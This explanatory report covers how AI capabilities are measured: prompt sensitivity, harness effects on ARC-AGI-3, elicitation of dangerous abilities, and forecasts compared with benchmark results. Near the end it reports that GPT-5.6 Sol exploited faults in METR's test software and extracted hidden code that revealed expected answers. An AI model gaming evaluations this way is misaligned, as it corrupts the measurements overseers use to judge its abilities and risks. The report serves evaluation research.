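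For each of 50 open models, Qin and colleagues averaged these changes over many questions. The averages ranged from 1.27 for the instruction-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 1.75 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Even 1.27 is large, since it is about the value for an effect that shrinks to 22% of its original size. The effects of many word groups changed even when the model gave the same answer to both prompts.

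A high value doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unreliable in use, because changes in different effects can cancel out. But models with lower values tended to answer more consistently when the prompt changed.

### What makes models less sensitive

Qin and colleagues identified four factors that go with lower sensitivity:

- *Supervised fine-tuning.* Almost all models trained on instructions or conversations were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
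- *Size.* Within a series, larger models were less sensitive.
- *Dense architecture.* A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive, even compared with dense models that used a similar number of parameters per token. The researchers suggest that a small change in the prompt may send tokens to different subnetworks.
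- *Solved examples in the prompt.* Going from no examples to one usually brought the largest improvement, and further examples added less.

The same pattern appeared on open-ended tasks with paraphrased or reordered instructions. All four factors mainly stabilised the effects of small groups of words, which were already the most stable. They did much less to stabilise the effects of large groups. This may be why a model can handle simple questions reliably in any format but still be erratic on a question where many details matter at once.

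The evidence on model size is the most contradictory. In Su and colleagues' experiment, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the score gap between Llama's best and worst separators from 18 to 16 points on MMLU and from 5.8 to 2.6 on ARC Challenge. On CommonsenseQA, the gap grew from 29 to 40 points. Sadrieh reports that Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

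Some of this disagreement probably comes from how difficult the questions are for each model. If a model has an independent 98% chance of answering a question correctly with each prompt, it will answer correctly with all of 12 prompts 78% of the time. With a 60% chance, it will almost never do so. A larger model's scores are therefore likely to vary less on a test that is easy for it, and to vary more again on a harder test. Errors caused by the format, as with the separators, add variation that has little to do with the model's knowledge.

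Solved examples can help or hurt for a similar reason. When they make clear what kind of answer is expected, other details of the prompt matter less. But they also make the prompt longer and more complicated, and an odd separator can hide where one example ends and the next begins.

Training on varied prompts does not reliably make models less sensitive to formatting and wording. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with randomly varying separators and saw no improvement, perhaps because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples. Sadrieh found that training on several paraphrases of each instruction raised average accuracy without reliably making individual answers more consistent. One reason may be that the paraphrases interfere with each other during training. For 57% of the parameters, at least two paraphrases produced adjustments in opposite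 directions, which partly cancel when averaged.

Sadrieh therefore adapted a technique for combining models. For each parameter, the training program calculates the direction of most of the adjustments and ignores those in the opposite direction. This and a related method nearly halved the variation in individual results when all of a model's parameters were trained, with little loss of accuracy. The result is promising, but it comes from four models, and the methods have not yet been tried on a large commercial one.

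### What remains unexplained

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a general mechanism. A network that classifies images tends to bring pictures of the same kind closer together in its internal representation as they pass through its layers. Liu and Chu found that language models do the opposite with prompts that have the same meaning. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the internal states of two such prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. They connect this distance to the output with the approximate bound

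|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ · ‖Δh‖

where Δ log p is the difference in the log probability of the correct token, Δh is the difference between the two internal states, and the gradient ∇ log p measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the state. When the states are far apart, the bound allows a large difference in the output.

However, a high upper bound does not by itself mean that the difference is large, and the approximation behind the formula is accurate only for states that are close together. The comparison with image networks is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image representations to a standard length before measuring distances, while a distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. They showed that forcing the two states to be equal at a chosen layer made the outputs more similar, but we would expect this of almost any network, so it is only weak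 evidence for the mechanism. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters.

None of these explanations lets a tester predict which of two equivalent prompts will work better without trying both. The line break and the exclamation mark were good separators for several models, and the question mark was the worst for both Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, but nobody has derived these results from the models' design or training data.

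It is also unclear how sensitive the strongest models of 2026 are. The newest OpenAI models that Kostić and colleagues tested were GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, small versions of a 2025 model. GPT-5 Mini lost 9.3 points on MMLU with synonyms and 1.8 points with rearranged sentences, about the same as much older models. Qin and colleagues tested only open models, because their method needs the probabilities of particular tokens for a huge number of altered prompts. Su and colleagues note that commercial services are also harder to test because the company may alter a prompt or choose between several models before answering.

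Developers could measure prompt sensitivity themselves, but *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of it, observed that the documents announcing widely used models often contained no such analysis. The strongest models probably give consistent answers to questions that are easy for them, whatever the format. But the human-marked GPQA results suggest that wording may still decide whether they correctly answer the questions they can only just answer, which matter most for judging what a new model can do.

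## Failed tests that did not show inability: Word in Context and ARC-AGI-3

A tester who has tried several prompts without success may suspect that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI's researchers suspected something like this in 2020, when GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings, but other people soon got much better results from the same model with different prompts. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on one set of puzzles, depending on how the software around it handled its memory.

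### GPT-3 and words with two senses

In the 2020 test, Word in Context, the model reads two sentences that share a word and judges whether the word has the same sense in both. For example, the right answer is no for "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". The word has the same sense in half of the pairs, so guessing scores 50%. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla.

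Wei and colleagues recount that Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3's design or training objective might explain its failure. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so its internal representation of a word in the first sentence can't draw on anything that comes later. Brown and colleagues suggested training a *bidirectional* model, in which each token can draw on the text on both sides, at about the size of GPT-3. This was sensible, since BERT, a far smaller bidirectional model, scores about 69% after fine-tuning.

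Google's PaLM later scored above chance without any such change. It processes text from left to right like GPT-3, but its largest version has 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much training compute. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone was enough, and list the task among emergent abilities.

Even the extra scale was unnecessary. Gwern Branwen, one of the two people credited with the discovery about commas, wrote that better prompts could raise GPT-3's own score above 70%. His figure seems to come from an experiment that a developer ran on 1 August 2020. According to *Re-Running Word in Context*, the notes to a later repeat of the experiment, the developer posted the method on "an obscure wiki" without a readable write-up. The code and its output survive.

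The developer split the task into three prompts. In each of the first two, GPT-3 received one of the sentences and completed a statement that the word was "another word for" something. In the third, it answered whether two people who had given these definitions were basically saying the same thing. GPT-3 defined "play" as "perform" for a speech that "did n't play well" and as "compete" for "Play football", then correctly answered that the meanings differed.

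GPT-3 judged 442 of 638 pairs correctly, or 69.3%. It scored 71.6% on nouns and 65.4% on verbs, so Branwen's figure holds for nouns but not quite for the whole test. Guessing on 638 pairs has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so luck can't explain a score 19 points above chance.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The developer used the development set, whose answers are public, rather than the hidden test set. A comment in the code gives an overall score of 67.2%, presumably from an earlier version, so the developer had probably adjusted the method after seeing results on the same pairs. That might account for a couple of percentage points of the score.

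Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, repeated the test with the original GPT-3, which OpenAI calls Davinci, and three later versions. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the model had to write out both meanings before its verdict. Brockman laid the examples out as plain text, as JSON (a standard format for structured data) or as computer code:

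| Model | Plain text | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci (original) | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| text-davinci-001 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| text-davinci-002 | 39% | 63% | 65% |
| text-davinci-003 | 68% | 69% | 67% |

The original model's 60% is well above chance but well below the 69% of 2020. The three separate prompts may have helped, because GPT-3 then had to answer only one small question at a time. Brockman warns that the later versions may have been trained on the questions, so their progress is harder to interpret. The 39% is odd, because random guessing would almost never produce so low a score on 638 pairs. Either this version tended to give the opposite of the right answer, or the scoring program failed to read many of its replies. A tester who had tried only plain text would have concluded that this version had lost the ability.

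We can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-3 could do the task better than chance, but less confident that it could reach 70%. PaLM could do the task in one step after a single example, whereas GPT-3 needed someone to break it into steps. This is a real difference between the models, but much smaller than the original scores suggested.

### Translation with no examples

The GPT-3 paper also underestimated how well the model could translate without solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, repeated its French-to-English test with new prompts. The simplest put "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" where the translation should go. Another said that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase. These are the scores for the larger of the two models they tried, where higher is better:

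| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, as published | 22.4 | 31.4 | | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's, repeated | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 | |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 | |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | | | |

Both new prompts, which contained no examples, beat OpenAI's published score with one example and the score from rerunning OpenAI's prompt with ten. They did not beat the published score with 64 examples. The rerun scores are lower than the published ones, so the two experiments must have differed in some way. Reynolds and McDonell may have misjudged the model's size. They took it to be the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but Schaeffer and colleagues list no model of that size among the four they tested through OpenAI's service. It is fairer to compare the new prompts with the rerun ones, because both ran on the same model.

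Adding one example to the simple prompt lowered GPT-3's score by almost 6 points, apparently because GPT-3 took the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuous story. A good prompt makes the wanted answer the only natural continuation, but an instruction can also leave other continuations open. After "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, a second French sentence is plausible because the passage might be longer than one sentence.

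Reynolds and McDonell argue that examples often show GPT-3 which of its existing skills to use rather than teach it a task. This is convincing for translation, since nobody could learn French from ten sentences. But their budget limited the measurements to this one language pair, and they give no figures for their broader claim that small changes in format would improve most of GPT-3's worst results without examples.

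### How much a failed search shows

Early users understood this problem well. In July 2020 Arram Sabeti wrote in a blog post, *GPT-3*, that when the model fails, this proves only that the prompt didn't work. We can make the point more precise. Let s(p) be a model's true success rate on a task with prompt p. Its capability is then

c = max s(p)

where the maximum is over all suitable prompts. Since c is at least as large as s(p) for any particular prompt, every accurately measured score, however low, is only a lower bound on the capability.

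A long search that fails is still evidence. Suppose that a share q of all sensible prompts would work, and a tester tries k of them at random. The chance that all of them fail is

m = (1 − q)^k

If 1% of prompts work, a tester who tries 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing them all fail, and needs to try about 300 to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%. If only one prompt in a thousand works, the tester needs about 3,000. A tester who has tried k random prompts without success can be 95% confident that the fraction of all such prompts that work is below about 3/k.

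How far this should change the tester's mind depends on what they believed before. If they gave the model a probability P of having the ability, then after k failures they should give it

P·m / (P·m + 1 − P)

If we start with a 50% probability that the model is capable, and still assume that 1% of prompts would work for a capable model, 50 failed prompts lower that probability only to 38%, and 300 lower it to about 5%.

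A skilled tester tries the most promising prompts first rather than choosing at random, so 50 attempts may be more informative than the formula implies. But one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Fifty prompts that all require an immediate verdict on a pair of sentences are almost the same prompt, and GPT-3 might have failed all of them.

Together, users can also try far more prompts than testers. If one sensible prompt in 10,000 works, a tester who tries 300 has a 3% chance of finding one. If 10,000 users each try one prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds one that works.

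### Lucky prompts and fresh questions

Trying many prompts can make a failure convincing, but it can also make a model seem to have an ability that it lacks, because the best of many scores will be too high by chance. On a two-choice test with 100 questions, a model that only guesses scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a tester tries 300 prompts with this model, the best score will typically be about 64%.

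Larger tests reduce the problem. If 300 prompts all produced random guesses on the 638 pairs in the Word in Context development set, the best would typically score only about 56%, far below the 2020 score of 69.3%.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, unused set. A guessing model then falls back to about 50%, while a prompt that really works keeps most of its advantage. Wei and colleagues mention that something like this happened to GPT-3, which scored about 55% on the Word in Context development set when given several examples but lost this small advantage on the hidden test set. The three-prompt method has not been checked this way, though its margin over chance is nearly four times as large as GPT-3's.

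Testers can also choose a prompt without knowing the correct answers. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) does this by choosing the prompt with the highest *mutual information*, which measures how much a model's output depends on the question. Mutual information is high when the model answers each question confidently but gives different answers to different questions. A prompt that always produces "yes" would have a mutual information of zero.

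Given 20 prompts for each of eight datasets, the selection method chose the best prompt on three. With the largest models, the prompts it chose closed, on average, 90% of the gap between average and best accuracy. For example, if the average prompt scored 50% and the best scored 60%, the chosen prompt would score 59%. Because the method never uses the right answers, it can't favour a prompt that got them right by luck. But it can only choose among prompts already written, and before August 2020 perhaps no list of prompts for Word in Context would have included the three-step method.

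### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) raises the same questions about agents, which act over many steps. The test is a collection of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

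The foundation, a non-profit usually called ARC Prize, had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. An average person would probably not complete them all.

The score depends on efficiency. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is roughly

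(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, though the official test stops the model after five times the typical human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that completes the first three as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A low score can therefore mean that the model didn't solve the game or that it solved it wastefully.

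When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In the prompt, ARC Prize told models little more than that they were playing a game and should try to win. It also deliberately avoided using an elaborate *harness*, the software that feeds the model its inputs, manages its memory and passes on its actions.

In ARC Prize's early experiments, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. On another game it scored 0% either way. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and choose sensible actions when given a suitable strategy. But the harness had been developed on three public games and helped on only some others, so ARC Prize concluded that such results are weak evidence of how a model would handle something truly new.

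Defining capability as the best score over all prompts is also flawed because a prompt can contain the answer. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Evaluators therefore have to decide which kinds of help are acceptable. The three-step method for Word in Context is a borderline case, since the developer chose the strategy but GPT-3 supplied the meanings and compared them.

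### What the software remembers between moves

A dispute about memory began before Astra, with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, where the software discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own online service. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off. With both settings on, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3%, above Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%.

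François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that he rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

When Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The *Provider Adapter harness* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran each at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

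| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

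Under the Standard harness, Astra had to rely on its notes, which it wrote in its own compact notation. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for three successive changes to two coloured mechanisms. If the notes omit something that matters later, the model has to work it out again. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total and finished about 3.7 times faster. This fits the idea that keeping the reasoning saved Astra from repeating it.

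Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness but hardly any under the other. Unexpectedly, Astra did worse with low effort than with none. This could be because, without a separate reasoning stage, more of its reasoning appears in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not explain the result, and it ran each setting only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

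### Which score answers which question

The Standard score is the right one for comparing models under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. That comparison makes Astra look almost 13 times as good. With the Standard harness for both models, the ratio is 62.7 to 7.8, or about 8. If both models kept their reasoning and used compaction, it would be 99.9 to 38.3, or about 2.6, though OpenAI ran that test of Sol itself. Extending a trend in these scores requires using the same harness throughout.

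The Provider Adapter score is more informative about what Astra can do. The harness uses settings available to ordinary customers and contains no strategy for these games. It is also arguably closer to the human test in one respect, since people, too, remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With this harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The Standard score is a valid lower bound, but it greatly understates what the model can do.

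TNW also reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticize "benchmaxxing", which they describe as running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. This is the same objection as the one about lucky prompts, and it explains very little of the gap here. The 99.9% is the best of six runs, but the six average 98.3%, and even the worst beats the best Standard run by 34 points. The games used for these scores are also not public. ARC Prize has the companies agree not to keep them, though it accepts in its testing policy that some may leak over time.

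ARC Prize does not regard either score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Scoring nearly 100% shows that Astra can learn how small, orderly environments work by experimenting, given the right support for its memory, but not how well it would do on problems that nobody designed to have a solution.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

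An underestimate matters most when the ability is dangerous, such as helping someone break into computer networks. Evaluators who test for such abilities therefore try to bring out the model's best performance, a process they call *elicitation*. Finding out what a determined user could achieve is more important to them than comparing different companies' models fairly.

Testers can start by giving the model the tools that such a user would have. In another experiment with ARC-AGI-3, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. ARC Prize says that these results reflect the model and its tools together. This is a drawback when comparing the model with unaided people, but it is useful for estimating danger, since a criminal would use the tools too.

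Repeated attempts follow the same arithmetic as repeated prompts, so 50 failures are weak evidence that a model cannot succeed at a harmful task once in a hundred tries. The number of attempts a test needs depends on how many an attacker could make. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can try thousands of times, while someone attacking a guarded network may be discovered after the first mistake.

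Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when prompted. Failing a prompt-only test is therefore weak evidence of what a model can't do if anyone can download its parameters and train it further. The evidence is stronger if people can use the model only through a company's service, the company offers no fine-tuning, and nobody steals the parameters. Testers also need a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, or they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

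Because elicitation is never complete, a developer can add a *safety margin*, treating a model as dangerous before its measured score reaches the level that would cause concern. If a 50% success rate would be dangerous, a developer using a 20-point margin would tighten its precautions at 30%. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Twenty points would have just covered GPT-3's improvement on Word in Context, but not Sol's gain of about 30 points on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's of 37, or Opus 4.6's jump from 0% to 97.1% on one game. A margin based on past gains will be too small if a new method brings a larger one.

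Testers can also check their search method by trying it on models known to have the ability. If the method misses the ability in 60% of those models, a failure on a new model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. A miss rate of 5% would make a failure much stronger evidence, though only for models and abilities similar to those in the check.

A negative result shows only that testers with a given level of skill, set of tools, number of attempts and amount of fine-tuning did not get the model to do the task. That can be enough to justify releasing a model for a while, especially if likely attackers have fewer resources than the testers. But the result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. TNW mentions, without giving details, that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level. If the same thing happened with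 a dangerous ability, a developer that had released the model because of the first score would have to test it again.

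## What forecasters expected and what models scored

Forecasters can also rely on judgement, weighing past trends against what they know of developers' plans. Several contests and surveys have recorded such forecasts, so we can compare them with later scores. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised one of the first. In his 2021 reply to the Stanford report, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, he argued that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from barely visible to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond. He therefore wanted people to start forecasting progress early, since the future is uncertain but "not unknowable".

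### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's group asked for forecasts of the best score any model would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave probability distributions, so their ranges could be checked as well as their central estimates.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
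|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the crowd's 90% ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the crowd had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Models almost reached the 2025 forecast in 2022. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. He had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

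The size of the forecasting error was partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. If Google had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast would have been too high.

The 6.9% score was also a poor guide for forecasters to what a determined team could achieve, because few people had tried the benchmark by mid-2021 and apparently none had used chain-of-thought prompting on it. Google later trained Minerva further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text and had it write out its working.

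Forecasts for the following year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but expected only about 72.5% on MMLU, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models' methods would give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored far above the range they had predicted.

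### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a larger tournament in 2022. It had 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects and others *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on many kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

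| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

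The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about at least one other technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Open Philanthropy's 2023 review of Metaculus forecasts cites an analysis of 64 earlier AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated AI progress. Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, individual participants did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

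The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

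GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, so chance could explain part of what looks like four years of progress in a few weeks. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time. Forecasters were asked for the best score of any model, and if ten such models took the test, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is nearly 40%. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

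### Single benchmarks and averages

A survey of 421 people about progress in 2025 had better results. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
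| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

On a fifth benchmark, made up of machine-learning research problems and scored so that 1 is the level of human experts, forecasters expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The FrontierMath forecast was less remarkable than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% after the survey opened but before many people had answered.

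The average score across benchmarks was somewhat easier to forecast than the individual scores in 2025, but hardly easier in 2022. Forecasts for the four 2025 benchmarks in the table were off by 10.1 points on average, while the forecast for their combined average was off by 6.6 points (62.5% forecast, 69.1% actual). In Steinhardt's contest, the corresponding errors for 2022 were 13.5 and 11.6 points. Averaging helped in 2025 because the overestimate on SWE-bench partly cancelled the underestimates. In 2022, one huge underestimate outweighed the other errors. Including more benchmarks in the average doesn't cancel errors that have a common cause.

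The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, has been more regular. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025. Adding this rate to GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, cites a slightly later Epoch AI estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

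The trend could still change, as it did in April 2024. Before then, the best score grew about half as fast, at roughly 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended that slower trend to September 2026 would have been about 17 points too low, an error as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Progress may be speeding up again. METR spent from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is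 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Even an accurate forecast of the index would not have predicted the rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. By then Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would mean the best model solved only about 9% of the others.

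One benchmark can move much faster than the average because the formula behind the index gives each benchmark its own slope. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart in Ho and colleagues' original estimates and about 24 points apart on the published index, so one unit is about 23 points. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5 by 17 points, or about 0.74 units. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, that lead would raise a score of 5% to about 32%. Raising it to 97.6% would require a slope of about 9. In July 2025 nobody could have estimated the slope for Tier 4 well, because every model was still near the bottom of the curve.

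An average can also hide large differences between abilities measured at the same time. OpenAI reports that its coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models. A manager deciding which work to give the agents needs the separate figures.

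### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts concern the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures this. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled people to do most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that can be written as

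P(t) = σ(β·log₂(h/t))

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capabilities index, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which gives β ≈ 0.56. The curve predicts that it would complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, so it should sometimes succeed on tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon is also not the time the model spends working. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

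The people METR hires don't know the projects in advance, so they take longer than a company's own staff would. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that a new contractor could do in two hours. METR also chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that models do worse on messier work.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

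The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, close to METR's long-run average since 2019. Among more recent models, it had doubled about every four months. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. The panel may have extrapolated reasonably from the long-run trend when the recent trend was the better guide.

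### When the measurement fails

METR is running out of tasks long enough to test new models. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a forecast of a 40-hour horizon could come true without anyone being able to confirm it. METR has also changed how it measures horizons. In January, METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of 33 models, though most new values fell within the old margins of error. Correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

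GPT-5.6 Sol caused a more serious problem by cheating. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model exploited faults in the test software more often than any other public model METR had examined with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
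|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second range is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

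The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. A forecast that a model would pass 24 hours by mid-2026 would be wrong under the first rule and right under the other two. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models, which meant using the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested it.

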